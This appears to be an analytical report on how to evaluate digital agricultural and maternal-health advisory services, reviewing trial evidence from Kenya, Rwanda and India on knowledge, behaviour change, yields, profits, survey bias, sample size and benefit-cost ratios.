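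"Up to" describes the best result, which could be a single farmer's. A ratio of profits can also be large because the starting profit was small. Suppose a farmer spends $260 on a maize crop and sells it for $300, a profit of $40. Next season her yield is 1.6 times as high, so at the same price she sells the crop for $480. She spends $292, so her profit is $188, 4.7 times the old one. If her costs had been $150 and then $182, her profit would have risen by the same $148 but only about doubled.

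The ratio also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the adviser. Suppose the rains were good, and the earnings of similar neighbours without the adviser rose from $40 to $160 in the same season. The adviser would then have added $28, or 17.5% more than she would have earned without it. Comparing users with non-users in the same season would account for the weather, but users may have been better off to begin with. A reader also needs to know how many farmers there were, who chose them, and whether anyone measured their harvests and costs. Those measurements matter here because Virtual Agronomist itself estimates target yields and potential profits.

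Randomized trials of comparable help have found much smaller average gains. *One Size Fits All?* found that a mobile app giving personalized advice on rice nutrients raised yields by 7% and profits by 10% in Nigeria. Deutschmann, Duru and colleagues (2019) found that a Kenyan programme, which offered credit as well as training to tackle several obstacles at once, raised maize production by 26% and profits by 16%. A Virtual Agronomist user may well have made 4.7 times as much as before, but until iSDA publishes a proper comparison, a ministry deciding whether to offer such a tool to everyone should expect an average gain closer to those in the trials.

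### The case for asking users

Surveys and logs have advantages. They produce results in weeks, while a trial large enough to measure profit may need thousands of farmers and a full season, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Users also know things that researchers do not, such as whether the local shop stocks the product or whether anyone is free to do the weeding, and it would be condescending to ignore their judgement. Watching people use a service also exposes faults that accuracy tests would miss. When Precision Development tested one of its apps, users had trouble finding the language setting because they kept tapping the text labels instead of the icons beside them.

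Respecting users' judgement means asking them about things they can observe. They are the best judges of whether advice was clear, convenient and affordable. But neither a farmer nor an agronomist can observe the harvest the farmer would have had without the advice. Surveys can instead ask people with and without the service the same neutral question, such as how much they harvested, and researchers can compare the answers. Asking a farmer whether the season was better "because of the advisory" requires her to estimate the effect herself.

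*Beyond the model*, an article by Kpodo, Jagannath R and colleagues for the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), proposes evaluating AI advisers at three levels. The model level covers factual accuracy and reasoning. The system level covers relevance, usefulness and people's experience of the service in the field, so most usage and satisfaction figures belong there. The process level covers governance, risk control and the role of human experts. The article also calls for results to be broken down by gender and social group, which would show which groups are poorly served despite a good average.

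This is a better guide to building a service than benchmark scores alone. But they propose to track usability, access, reach, trust, adoption and agency, not harvests or income, so a service could do well at every level without making farmers any better off. Others connected with IFPRI want evidence of later effects. *From Pilots to Proof* (Sirsikar, Mohan and Pradhan, 2026) describes a panel in Bangalore at which Kishore Kumar, who works on digital innovations at the crop research institute ICRISAT, argued that reach alone cannot measure success and that services should have to show that farmers' decisions changed.

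## Knowledge and changed behaviour

Evaluators can measure the effect of advice at several stages between hearing it and acting on it. For example, they can check whether a farmer knows that lime treats acidic soil, whether she intends to buy some, whether she says she bought it, and whether she did buy it. Some farmers who know about lime will not plan to buy it, some who plan to buy it will not do so, and some who never bought it will say that they did.

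| Stage | Usual measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Quiz | The wording can give away the answer |
| Intending | Question about plans | Stating a plan costs nothing |
| Saying one did it | Survey, often by phone | Poor memory and politeness |
| Doing it | Purchase record, redeemed coupon, vaccination card, observation | Records miss what happens elsewhere, and observation is expensive |

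Surveys are the usual choice because they are cheap and can cover any behaviour. They are open to courtesy bias, which is people's tendency to tell interviewers what they seem to want to hear. A comparison group does not remove this bias, because farmers who have received messages about lime know which answer will please the interviewer, and other farmers may not. If 10% of each group used lime, and a further 5% of the messaged group and 1% of the comparison group falsely claimed to have used it, the survey would show 15% against 11%, a gain of four percentage points even though the advice had no effect.

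To avoid relying on self-reports, researchers can give everyone in both groups a numbered discount coupon and have local shops record who redeems it. The record does not depend on people's memory or politeness, but it misses purchases made without the coupon, and it shows what people buy at a reduced price. It also does not show whether people use what they buy, since a bag of lime may sit unopened in a shed. Only a visit to the field would reveal that, and people may behave differently when they expect a visitor.

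### Six text-message programmes in Kenya and Rwanda

*Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what farmers do after receiving phone advice. It covers six randomized trials, five in Kenya and one in Rwanda, with 128,000 maize farmers between 2015 and 2019. KALRO, a Kenyan public research agency, ran one of the programmes. The nonprofits Innovations for Poverty Action and Precision Development ran two together, and One Acre Fund, which sells farm supplies on credit, ran three. The programmes sent prepared text messages and did not use chatbots.

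All six programmes recommended agricultural lime, a cheap powder that makes soil less acidic. In the Kenyan samples with data, only 7% to 12% of farmers had ever used it. Four programmes also recommended particular fertilizers. Farmers received between one and 28 messages in a season, depending on the programme.

Following the advice meant buying lime where the programme's soil data showed a need for it, and not buying it elsewhere. The researchers counted orders placed with One Acre Fund for its programmes and used coupons for the others. One coupon offered a choice between 10 kilos of lime and a bar of soap, so that even a farmer with no cash could show whether she wanted lime.

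| Outcome | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Has heard of lime | 1.21 (0.95 to 1.53) | 3 |
| Knows that lime treats acidic soil | 1.53 (1.38 to 1.70) | 8 |
| Followed the advice on lime | 1.19 (1.11 to 1.27) | 2 |
| Bought a recommended fertilizer | 1.27 (1.15 to 1.40) | 1 |
| Followed the advice overall | 1.22 (1.16 to 1.29) | 2 |

Surveys in four of the trials show how much measured knowledge depends on the wording of the question. In the comparison groups, 58% to 81% of farmers said they had heard of lime, but only 14% to 45% mentioned it when interviewers asked, without offering options, what could be done about acidic soil.

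An odds ratio of 1.22 sounds larger than it is. Suppose 10% of farmers would follow the advice without any messages:

1. Their odds are 10 to 90, or 0.111.
2. Multiplying by 1.22 gives new odds of 0.136.
3. Dividing 0.136 by 1.136 turns the odds back into a share, 11.9%.

So the messages change the behaviour of about one farmer in 50. The same odds ratio would raise a baseline of 4% to only 4.8%, and a baseline of 30% to 34.3%. In the trials, between 4% and 32% of farmers in the comparison groups followed the advice on lime. The gains in percentage points differed between programmes by more than chance would explain, while the odds ratios were compatible with a single common effect. A ministry planning a similar service should apply the odds ratio to its own farmers' current behaviour instead of expecting a gain of two percentage points everywhere.

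An increase of two percentage points can still be worth the cost. Fabregas and colleagues estimate that three messages about lime cost at most three cents per farmer, or about $1.50 for each additional farmer who tries it. Large in-person field days in western Kenya raised lime purchases by about four percentage points, but cost $38 to $46 per additional farmer.

A small trial would probably have missed the effect. KALRO's trial had only 773 farmers. If the true odds ratio for lime was 1.19, as in the six trials combined, a trial of that size had only about one chance in eight of detecting it. KALRO's estimate was 0.87, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.42, which could be mistaken for evidence that the programme failed. Small samples probably explain some of the apparently mixed record of phone advice.

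### What farmers said and what they bought

Four of the trials had both survey answers and purchase records for lime. On average, the odds ratio from the surveys was 1.19 times the one from the records (95% interval 1.03 to 1.38). A discrepancy of this size can more than double the measured gain. At a baseline of 10%, an odds ratio of 1.19 from the records means a gain of 1.7 percentage points, while a survey that inflates the ratio by another factor of 1.19 would show a gain of 3.6 points.

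The gap arose in the two trials by Innovations for Poverty Action and Precision Development, either because some farmers claimed purchases they had not made or because they had bought lime without using the coupon. In the larger trial, with 5,890 farmers, the researchers could check farmers' answers against a survey of the shops' stock. Among farmers who said they had used lime but had not redeemed the coupon, 17% of those who named a shop named one that had not stocked lime in that period, compared with 9% among farmers whose answers agreed with the records. The first group was also 5 percentage points more likely to be unable to name the shop.

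This suggests some false reporting, but not much. The 9% suggests that even truthful farmers mixed up shops, or that the stock survey had gaps. Some unrecorded purchases were probably real. About a third of the farmers also belonged to One Acre Fund programmes, through which they could buy lime. These farmers more often reported following the advice but did not redeem more coupons. Fabregas and colleagues conclude that the true effect probably lies between the two estimates, and they rely on the lower one, from the records. Precision Development partly funded the research and Kremer sits on its board, so it is reassuring that the main result does not depend on what farmers reported.

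The results for fertilizer were different. In KALRO's comparison group, 81% of farmers reported using a recommended fertilizer, but only 41% had redeemed a coupon for one. In the other two trials with both measures, about 15% reported use and 2% had redeemed a coupon. The coupon records clearly missed most purchases. Yet the estimated effect of the messages did not differ significantly between surveys and records, and the survey estimate was, if anything, lower. Unrecorded purchases distort the measured level of fertilizer use, but they need not create a false effect if they are equally common in both groups.

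Evaluators therefore cannot apply a standard discount to survey results, because the error can be large for one product and absent for another in the same trial, with the same farmers and interviewers. They also cannot assume that people will answer accurately about subjects that aren't sensitive, such as lime and fertilizer.

### More information did not sell more lime

Much of the appeal of AI advisers is that they can tailor answers and respond to follow-up questions. Several of the trials tested simpler versions of both.

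In one trial, some farmers received general messages about lime, while others also learned how acidic the soil was in their area, how much lime to use and what it cost. The second group knew more about lime afterwards but was not detectably more likely to buy it. One Acre Fund ran a similar comparison, in which the detailed messages also gave the expected gain in yield, and it too found no clear difference. In another trial, some farmers received a call from a field officer as well as the texts. The call made more farmers aware of lime but did not measurably change what they bought. When the call was optional, only 13% of farmers asked for it. Fewer than 1% of One Acre Fund's farmers used a free hotline.

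This result gives reason to doubt that a chatbot will succeed because it can say more, but the test was narrow. The officers could clarify the messages but gave no new information, and the organisations chose the topic. A farmer who rings a chatbot because something is eating her beans already wants an answer, and may be more willing to act on it than someone who receives an unexpected text about soil acidity.

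Repetition helped a little. Each additional text raised lime purchases by 0.2 to 0.4 points, and almost all of that gain came from the second message. Messages sent in only one season had little effect in the next (odds ratio 1.06, 0.95 to 1.18), while farmers who got them in both seasons had an odds ratio of 1.29 in the second season. The messages worked about as well on farmers who already knew of lime as on those who did not.

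The messages seem to have worked partly as well-timed reminders, since their effect was not largest among the farmers with most to learn and did not last into the next season. A quiz is therefore a poor proxy for behaviour. Detailed messages taught farmers more but did not increase lime purchases, while plain messages prompted purchases by farmers who had little left to learn.

### PROMPTS: knowledge and care in pregnancy

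The closest counterpart in health is the trial of PROMPTS, the Kenyan text service for pregnant women and new mothers. PROMPTS sends reminders and advice, and lets women text questions to a helpdesk. Software classifies the questions by topic and urgency, answers about 86% of them automatically and passes the rest to trained staff.

*Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* describes how researchers randomly divided 40 health facilities in eight counties into two equal groups. They recruited 6,139 women who came for pregnancy check-ups in late 2021 and invited those at one group of facilities to join PROMPTS. Interviewers phoned the women near the end of pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after the birth, and about nine in ten of those eligible responded. In the first survey, 85% of women from the PROMPTS facilities said they had received pregnancy advice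 by text, compared with 9% of the others.

The researchers grouped their outcomes into six domains and combined the measures in each into an index. The table gives the effect on each index in standard deviations, with one measure from that index as an example.

| Domain | Effect (95% interval) | Example | Comparison group | PROMPTS group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.12) | Questions on danger signs in pregnancy answered correctly | 67% | 71% |
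| Preparing for birth | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | Preparations made, such as saving money | 1.33 | 1.49 |
| Routine care | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.11) | Had the recommended check-ups after birth | 41% | 48% |
| Care for danger signs | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.08) | Sought care for a danger sign in the newborn | 22% | 23% |
| Newborn care | 0.09 (0.07 to 0.12) | Always put the baby to sleep on its back | 3% | 5% |
| Content of care after birth | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.12) | A provider examined the mother | 54% | 61% |

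These effects are small, but at 74 cents per woman the service might still justify its cost, particularly if the extra check-ups after birth are real. The results were weakest for danger signs, where delay in seeking care is most dangerous. Women learned more danger signs of pregnancy, but not of the weeks after birth, and the overall index of seeking care for danger signs did not clearly rise.

Some of the results are also less secure than the table suggests. The estimates adjust for initial differences between the women and facilities, such as age and schooling, which is a legitimate way to gain precision and hardly changes the size of the effects. Without the adjustment, however, only the results for knowledge and newborn care remain statistically significant once the researchers correct for testing six domains. Forty facilities is a small sample, even with thousands of women in them.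 The results also depend on which measures go into each index. An earlier version of the paper, *Empowering patients across the maternal-newborn care continuum* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2024), reported an effect of 0.10 for routine care, using four measures. The final index has eight, and the effect fell to 0.07.

Women reported every outcome by phone. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that women may have misremembered or given answers meant to please. The answers about care after birth seem especially prone to these errors, because PROMPTS told women that a provider should examine them and discuss family planning. Those women may have insisted on an examination, but they may also have been more likely to remember one. Clinic records could help distinguish these explanations.

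The women's wish to please cannot have been overwhelming, though. PROMPTS told mothers to put babies to sleep on their backs, but only 5% of the women in the PROMPTS group said they always did. If the women had been eager to give the recommended answer, that figure would have been much higher.

In the trial, 94% of mothers in the PROMPTS group said they breastfed exclusively, compared with 93% in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Innovations for Poverty Action's summary of the trial, *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care*, nevertheless lists breastfeeding among the practices that improved.

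PROMPTS also offers limited evidence about either AI or low literacy. The trial tested the whole package, so the results don't show how much the automated helpdesk contributed beyond the scheduled texts. PROMPTS had no audio version at the time, and 95% of the women could read English or Swahili without difficulty.

### Kilkari: voice calls where fewer women read

Kilkari, the Indian government's weekly voice call, comes closer to reaching the people who most need spoken advice. *The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program* reports a trial with 5,095 pregnant women in four districts of Madhya Pradesh. Only 56% could read a sentence, and about 30% could open and read a text message. The researchers individually assigned 2,695 women to receive up to 72 calls and 2,400 to receive none. They interviewed 4,423 of the women after the child's first birthday, and the interviewers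 did not know who had received the calls.

During the trial, 44% of women changed their SIM card, which ended their calls, and delivery was also disrupted when a phone company that carried the calls went bankrupt. The results below are intention-to-treat effects, so they include women whose calls had stopped.

The calls did not improve the main outcome, exclusive breastfeeding for six months, which was 10.8% with the calls and 10.4% without. Use of reversible contraception rose from 30.0% to 33.7%, mostly because more couples used condoms. The share of children with their ten-week vaccinations rose from 72.0% to 74.8%. The increase in contraception is fairly convincing, since the researchers had named it as an outcome in their published plan. The vaccination result only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers compared more than a hundred outcomes, about one in 20 of which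 would reach significance by chance even if the calls had no effect. The share of mothers who began breastfeeding immediately fell from 72% to 68%, and the same caution applies to that result.

Most answers about family planning knowledge barely changed. One exception was whether women knew to ask a health provider about family planning. After the trial, 84% of women who had received the Kilkari calls knew this, compared with 80% of the others. *Another voice in the crowd* notes that most Kilkari messages encourage listeners to contact their local health worker, but the share of women who had asked one about family planning since the birth was 29% in both groups.

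Mothers may also answer the breastfeeding question wrongly because they understand it differently, rather than out of politeness. An earlier national survey had put exclusive breastfeeding in Madhya Pradesh at 58%. The Kilkari interviewers asked whether a mother had breastfed exclusively and then whether she had ever given the baby water, honey, animal milk, tea or *janam ghutti*, a herbal tonic. Only about 10% said yes to the first question and no to the second. Many mothers took "only breast milk" to mean that breast milk was the baby's only food, and they did not count water or tonics as food. They were answering honestly, and they understood the advice to give only breast milk in the same way. Kenya's 93% is for younger babies in a different country, but similar follow-up questions might well have lowered it.

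Families also had reasons to ignore the weekly recorded calls. Mothers trusted the older relatives in their homes who recommended the tonic, and many believed that it kept babies healthy. Condom use was perhaps easier to change because husbands often answered the phone and heard the messages too.

### Whether the new behaviour helps

For vaccination, an evaluator can usually count a clear change in behaviour as a benefit without waiting to measure illness, because earlier research has established that the standard childhood vaccines prevent disease. Vaccination is also easy to verify, since a trained worker gives the dose and it is recorded on a card. The Kilkari researchers used these cards to measure vaccination, the only outcome for which they did not rely on the mother's account.

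The benefit of check-ups is less certain because it depends on what happens during them. The PROMPTS researchers cite evidence that visits in poorer countries often last under five minutes, and that fewer than 60% of women in Kenya received a full examination or advice on key topics. Another such visit may achieve little, so it is worth asking what the provider did as well as whether the woman went.

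The contraception results in the Kilkari trial are harder still to interpret. Reversible methods became more common, but sterilisation since the birth fell from 14.9% to 12.9%, and the share of women currently using any family planning stayed at about 69%. Some couples may have avoided a permanent operation they did not want, while others may have swapped a very reliable method for condoms, which fail more often. A rise in condom use would count as success in both cases, so it would help to know how many couples had the number of children they wanted.

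In farming, the same purchase can pay off in one field and not in another. In the areas where the text messages recommended lime, 68% of soil samples were strongly acidic by the standard threshold, so some farmers probably had less need of it. They risked little money, since the messages added less than a dollar to what farmers spent on lime. Fertilizer is a bigger risk because another 10 kilos costs about $7.40 and the return depends on rain and the price of maize. Fabregas and colleagues had no data on harvests, so their estimate that a very large programme could return $46 for each dollar spent relies on yields from other experiments.

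Behaviour change is harder to measure with chatbots than with the text-message programmes. An agronomist can check a fixed message once, before anyone receives it, but a chatbot gives each caller a different answer, and some answers are wrong. A count of farmers who followed its advice would include those who followed a wrong dose, and it would have no equivalent in the comparison group, which received no answers. A trial can avoid both problems by choosing a few sound practices in advance, such as planting a recommended variety or treating seed, and recording how many farmers in each group adopt them, regardless of what the chatbot said.

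## Adoption without benefit

Adoption without benefit occurs when people follow advice but their income, harvest or health does not improve. For example, a cotton grower might buy the seed a phone service recommends, water her field more often and spend $30 more than usual, yet earn no more than she would have without the service. Researchers who recorded only her purchases would count her as a success.

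There are three possible explanations, and a trial's results can look the same under all of them.

The advice may be wrong for a particular farmer's land. Cole and colleagues explain that Ama Krushi, the voice service in Odisha, does not recommend flood-tolerant rice seed for highland fields or drought-tolerant seed for lowland ones. A service that mixed up the two kinds of land would lead farmers to buy the wrong seed. Advice can also be wrong because it is designed to produce the largest harvest when a smaller one would be more profitable.

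Correct advice may not help farmers who lack something else they need, such as credit, rain or a buyer. Sugarcane growers in western Kenya get fertilizer on credit from the company that buys their cane. Figures in *Harnessing ICT to Increase Agricultural Production* (Casaburi, Kremer and colleagues, 2013) imply that about 10% of plots normally received no fertilizer and about 39% received it late. Advice on when to apply fertilizer could not help those growers much. The researchers gave some growers a hotline for reporting delivery problems, and the share of plots without fertilizer fell by 3.8 percentage points.

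Or the benefit may be real, but too small for the study to detect among the ordinary ups and downs of farming.

The explanation determines whether to correct the advice, supply what is missing, or run a larger trial. Researchers can test the advice by applying it to some plots on a farm and not to others. To test whether farmers also need something else, such as credit, they can give some farmers advice alone and others advice with credit. They can judge whether a trial was too small by checking whether its confidence interval includes a worthwhile gain.

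Comparing farmers who follow advice with those who do not cannot replace these tests. Precision Development (PxD), which built Ama Krushi, ran a trial of text messages for Kenyan maize and bean growers. PxD's *Kenya LR2020 Cropping Series Randomization* reports that the messages did not detectably change either practices or yields, although farmers who followed more of the recommended practices had higher yields. Better land or more money may explain those farmers' higher yields.

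### The Avaaj Otalo hotline in Gujarat

The best-known case of apparent adoption without benefit comes from Cole and Fernando (2020), in *‘Mobile’ising Agricultural Advice*. They tested Avaaj Otalo with cotton growers from 2011 to 2013. Like Ama Krushi, the service combined weekly recorded calls about weather and crop conditions with a free hotline for asking agronomists questions.

The researchers recruited 1,200 households, 30 from each of 40 villages, and used a scratch-card lottery to assign them to three groups of about 400. One group could use the service, another could also attend a yearly training session, and the third got neither. The first two groups' results rarely differed, so the researchers mostly combined them. The farmers averaged about four years of schooling, so this is one of the more relevant trials for low-literacy settings.

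The service succeeded by the measures operators usually publish. Over two years, nearly 90% of the farmers with access called in, and 40% asked a question. They spent an average of seven hours on the service, including the weekly calls. Their trust in phone-based advice rose by almost six points on a ten-point scale.

They also reported farming differently. An index of their use of recommended cotton seeds, pesticides and fertilizers rose by 0.13 standard deviations. The share of farmers using a recommended cotton seed rose by about six percentage points. They spent roughly 20% more on seed and 15% more on irrigation.

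The table shows the effects on their harvests and profits. The percentages are relative to the control group's average before the trial, and the intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Outcome | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending on inputs | +8% | +2% to +14% |
| Cotton yield | +0.5% | −3.5% to +4.4% |
| Wheat yield | −2% | −11% to +7% |
| Cumin yield | +1% | −15% to +18% |
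| Farm profit | +1.4% | −3.7% to +6.5% |

Even the adoption is less certain than it looks. Cole and Fernando had no detailed analysis plan before they collected the data, partly because they could not know what farmers would ask about. They then examined many crops and inputs, which makes chance findings likely. After they corrected for the number of outcomes, the increase in the use of recommended inputs was no longer statistically significant, and they advise caution in interpreting it.

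Farmers also reported their own purchases, so some may have given the answers they thought the surveyors wanted. Two results are reassuring. The share of farmers who said they had called the hotline with a question (55.5%) was close to the share in the service's records (53.5%). Farmers with access to Avaaj Otalo, which did not provide price information, were also no more likely than others to say they got such information by phone. Farmers could still have answered honestly about their calls but overstated how closely they followed the advice on seed.

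Cole and Fernando think the trial was probably too small to detect a gain in yield or profit. They calculated from their initial data that they could reliably detect a rise of 11.5% in cotton yield or 17.5% in profit. The final estimates were more precise, partly because they combine two years of harvests. A large average gain in cotton yield is therefore unlikely, but the trial cannot rule out a gain of 4%, the average that an earlier review found for similar services.

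The farmers' crops were worth about $2,690 a year, so revenue had to rise by only 1.1% to cover the extra $30 they spent on inputs. Cole and Fernando calculate that a 4% gain in yield would leave a farmer $77 better off after paying for those inputs, but they took the 4% from the review, whose interval runs from zero to 8%. With no gain in yield, the farmer would lose the $30.

The other two explanations remain possible. The estimated effect on cotton yield was positive in the first year and negative in the second, which could reflect chance or different weather. The trial did not test the recommended inputs on the farmers' own plots, so it cannot show whether the advice suited those plots. Because all three groups lived in the same villages, some advice may also have reached the comparison group, but allowing for contact between farmers barely changed the estimates.

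At the end of the study, the researchers offered farmers nine-month subscriptions for real money. Farmers were willing to pay about $2 on average for a service that had cost about $7 to provide for that period. Previous users would pay about 30 cents more than non-users. The service might raise a farmer's income by $77 a year, but perhaps farmers doubted that it would, or expected to hear the advice from a neighbour. A commercial service could still be viable, because similar services cost about $2 per farmer per year at a large scale.

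### How many farmers a trial needs

A simple formula gives the approximate number of farmers needed in each of two equal groups:

n per group ≈ 16 × (variation ÷ effect)²

Here "variation" is the standard deviation of the outcome and "effect" is the gain the researchers want to detect, both as a percentage of the average. The 16 comes from the usual standards for a trial. The difference between two group averages has a standard error, or typical chance error, of variation × √(2 ÷ n). The true effect must be about 2.8 times that error for the trial to have an 80% chance of finding a significant result. Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8², or about 16, times the square of variation ÷ effect.

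Take a gain of 4%, with two illustrative figures for variation:

- If the outcome varies by 50% of its average, as yields might, the ratio is 12.5 and its square is about 156. The trial needs 2,500 farmers per group.
- If it varies by 150%, as profits might, the ratio is 37.5 and its square is about 1,406. The trial needs 22,500 farmers per group.

Tripling the variation makes the trial nine times as large, and so would looking for an effect a third of the size.

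Data from the two Indian trials suggest that these illustrations are reasonable for yield, but that profit differs greatly from place to place.

| Outcome before the trial | Variation | Farmers per group to detect 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton yield, Gujarat | 67% | 4,600 |
| Farm profit, Gujarat | 93% | 8,600 |
| Rice yield, Odisha | 62% | 3,800 |
| Rice profit, Odisha | 212% | 45,000 |

Profit can vary so much because it is the difference between two larger amounts. If a farmer spends $300 to grow a crop worth $400, a harvest 10% smaller cuts her profit by 40%. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a cost. Cole and Fernando valued the family's own labour at a hired worker's wage and counted it as a cost, which lowers measured profit on farms where relatives do most of the work.

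Researchers can reduce these numbers by following the same farmers for several seasons. A farmer's yield in one season only weakly predicts the next, so a second season adds almost as much information as a second set of farmers, and also makes the result less dependent on one year's weather. Combining several trials has a similar advantage if the services are similar enough for an average to make sense.

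Small trials also tend to exaggerate the gains they find to be significant. Suppose a service raises yields by 4%, and the standard error is 4 percentage points. Only estimates above about 8% will count as significant gains, so anyone who sees only those results will think the service works at least twice as well as it does.

### Kenyan sugarcane

A second experiment with the sugarcane growers tested text messages reminding them to weed their plots or prepare for a fertilizer delivery. Casaburi and colleagues assigned the 2,327 plots in groups of neighbours. They could use the company's harvest records instead of asking growers, because the company pays by weight and keeps records for every plot.

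Yields were 8% higher on plots whose growers were offered the messages. About two-thirds of those growers signed up, and the researchers estimated that signing up raised their yields by 11.5%. They calculated that the messages brought in $54 per farmer and cost about 30 cents.

A follow-up trial of the same messages did not confirm this. It had no significant effect on yields, according to *Harnessing ICT to Increase Agricultural Production* (2019), a later abstract of the same research. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Contract Farming, Technology Adoption, and Agricultural Productivity* reports that this trial took place a year later with different growers.

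The two results do not necessarily contradict each other. The true effect may be positive but well under 8%, or the messages may have been useful in one season but not the next. Given the company's records, misreported harvests are unlikely to explain the first result. A company planning to send such messages to all its growers should expect much less than $54 per farmer.

### Rice in Odisha

The Odisha trial was much larger, so it could detect smaller effects. Cole and colleagues offered Ama Krushi to a random half of their 13,675 rice growers. The survey results below cover the main seasons of 2021 and 2022 and come from the smaller group of 5,204, about 80% of whom answered each survey.

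Farmers used the service lightly. In the first season they answered 55% of its calls and spent an average of 28 minutes on it, and only 4% submitted a question. Offering the service still raised an index of knowledge by 0.11 standard deviations and indices of recommended practices by 0.05 to 0.11. The table shows the effects on production.

| Outcome | Comparison group | Effect of the offer | Adjusted p-value |
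|---|---|---|---|
| Land planted with rice, both seasons | 0.83 hectares | +1.8% | 0.32 |
| Yield, both seasons | 3,047 kg per hectare | +1.74% | 0.18 |
| Harvest, both seasons | 2,468 kg | +4.12% | 0.01 |
| Lost over half the crop, 2022 | 20.8% of farmers | −2.0 percentage points | 0.05 |
| Rice profit, 2021 | $104 | +4.2% | 0.86 |

The adjusted p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this strong if the service had no effect, allowing for the number of related outcomes tested. A value below 0.05 or 0.10 usually counts as significant. By that standard, the larger harvest is well established but the higher yield is not. PxD's *Customized Digital Advice Can Help Farmers Reduce Crop Loss* (2025) nevertheless includes the yield gain among results reported as significant at the 10% level after this adjustment, unless otherwise noted.

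Harvest is yield multiplied by area, so it can grow even when yield does not. Farmers with the service seem to have planted slightly more land, especially those whose yields had been low. Extra land takes extra seed and work, so a 4% larger harvest does not mean that farmers were 4% better off. In 2021, the estimated value of the harvest rose by about $20 per farmer and costs rose by about $11, though neither figure is precise.

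Among the 1,929 farmers who answered detailed questions in person, the estimated profit gain was about $4, with an interval from a loss of $20 to a gain of $29. The estimated 4.2% gain could easily be due to chance, and the trial could also have missed a gain several times as large.

### Bad weather

Much of the benefit seems to have come in bad weather. In September 2021, heavy rain submerged rice fields in part of the study area. Farmers there with access to Ama Krushi harvested 9.4% more than the comparison group and earned about $30 more. The comparison farmers in that part only broke even on average that season. In the rest of the study area, the estimated gain in harvest was about 1%.

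In areas that had too little rain in 2022, 27.8% of comparison farmers lost more than half their crop, and access to Ama Krushi lowered that share by 5.8 percentage points. The service's advice could plausibly have made this difference, because the service advises farmers to delay sowing until enough rain has fallen and, after heavy rain, advises them on reapplying fertilizer and controlling pests.

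Ama Krushi did not appear to help farmers when a river overflowed in August 2022. In the flooded areas, 45% of comparison farmers lost more than half their crop, and farmers with the service did about as badly. The service had no advance information about the flood, and there may be little a farmer can do for a flooded field. The advice seems to have been sound but unable to help in these conditions. But the estimate is imprecise, and the service could have raised or lowered yields by roughly 10%.

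The results for different kinds of weather are less certain than the overall harvest result. Cole and colleagues did not design the trial to study weather events and identified them after the seasons were over. After adjustment for multiple comparisons, the p-values for the larger harvest after heavy rain and the smaller losses in dry areas are both 0.07. Both findings are promising but need to be tested in another trial.

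If they are right, a trial in two mild years could show almost no benefit from advice that saves many crops in a bad year. Evaluators should therefore ask about crop losses as well as average yields. Cole and colleagues asked about losses only in the second season, so they could not check whether the service had also prevented losses in 2021.

### Measuring yields by satellite

To check for misreported harvests and the effect of missing responses, Cole and colleagues also estimated yields from satellite images:

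1. Before the service began, interviewers recorded the boundary of each farmer's main rice plot with a GPS device.
2. Over the two seasons, field staff carried out 1,247 crop cuts, in which they harvest and weigh the rice from a measured part of a field. This is the most trusted way to measure yield, but it is expensive.
3. The researchers matched the crop cuts to satellite images, which show how green and dense the plants are. They tried several statistical models and chose the one that best predicted the yields and their changes from year to year.
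4. They used this model to predict yields for the whole sample, including farmers who had not answered the surveys.

The model's typical error was 1,194 kg per hectare, more than a third of the average crop-cut yield. Such errors partly cancel out across thousands of plots. A more serious problem is that the model overestimates low yields and underestimates high ones. If it shrank every difference by half, a true gain of 4% would look like 2%. The crop cuts also included few fields with heavy losses, so the model may do worst in the conditions where Ama Krushi seemed most useful.

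The table compares three estimates of the service's effect on the yield of the main rice plot. All three cover the same farmers, and all but the last use the harvest that farmers reported.

| How yield was estimated | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported harvest ÷ area the farmer reported each season | +3.5% | +1.9% |
| Reported harvest ÷ area mapped before the 2021 season | +2.4% | −0.2% |
| Satellite prediction for the mapped area | +0.9% | −0.3% |

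All three estimates are positive in 2021, though only the satellite estimate is statistically significant. In 2022 the satellite estimate is close to zero, including in the full sample of more than 13,000 farmers. Cole and colleagues suggest that farmers had planted different parts of their plots by then, so the old boundaries no longer matched the crop. This would explain why the satellite result agrees with the reported harvest when both are based on the old map.

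Their explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. The survey estimates for 2022 have margins of error of three to four percentage points, so a gap of about two points could be due to chance. It could also arise if farmers with the service reported their land or harvests differently. According to the paper's abstract, the satellite data confirm that reporting bias does not explain the survey results, but the evidence from the second season is not strong enough to support that claim.

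The satellite data are better evidence on missing responses. Predicted yields were similar for farmers who answered the surveys and those who did not, so the survey results probably apply to both.

Satellite images are also of limited use for measuring benefit. The main plot made up less than 15% of these farmers' rice land, so the images could miss changes elsewhere. They also don't show what a farmer spent, so a trial that relied on them could show that fertilizer improved the crop but not whether it cost more than the extra rice was worth.

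### Benefit-cost ratios

A benefit-cost ratio divides the value of a service's benefits by its cost. PxD's *2025 Annual Impact Report* lists a ratio of 12:1 to 19:1 among its headline figures, with a footnote that the estimate comes from Ama Krushi. The report does not give a confidence interval.

Cole and colleagues show how such a ratio is built in their working paper of February 2025. For the service's operations in 2021, their main calculation is:

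1. Access to the service raised a farmer's rice profit by an estimated $4.42.
2. The service reached 1.37 million farmers, for a total benefit of $6.06 million.
3. It cost $0.97 million to run.
4. Dividing the benefit by the cost gives a ratio of 6.2.

The 95% interval for this ratio runs from −28.5 to 41.0, meaning anything from a loss of $28.50 to a gain of $41 for farmers per dollar spent on the service. Neither extreme is likely, but an interval this wide means the trial establishes little about average profit. Multiplying the $4.42 estimate by 1.37 million farmers gives a total that is just as uncertain.

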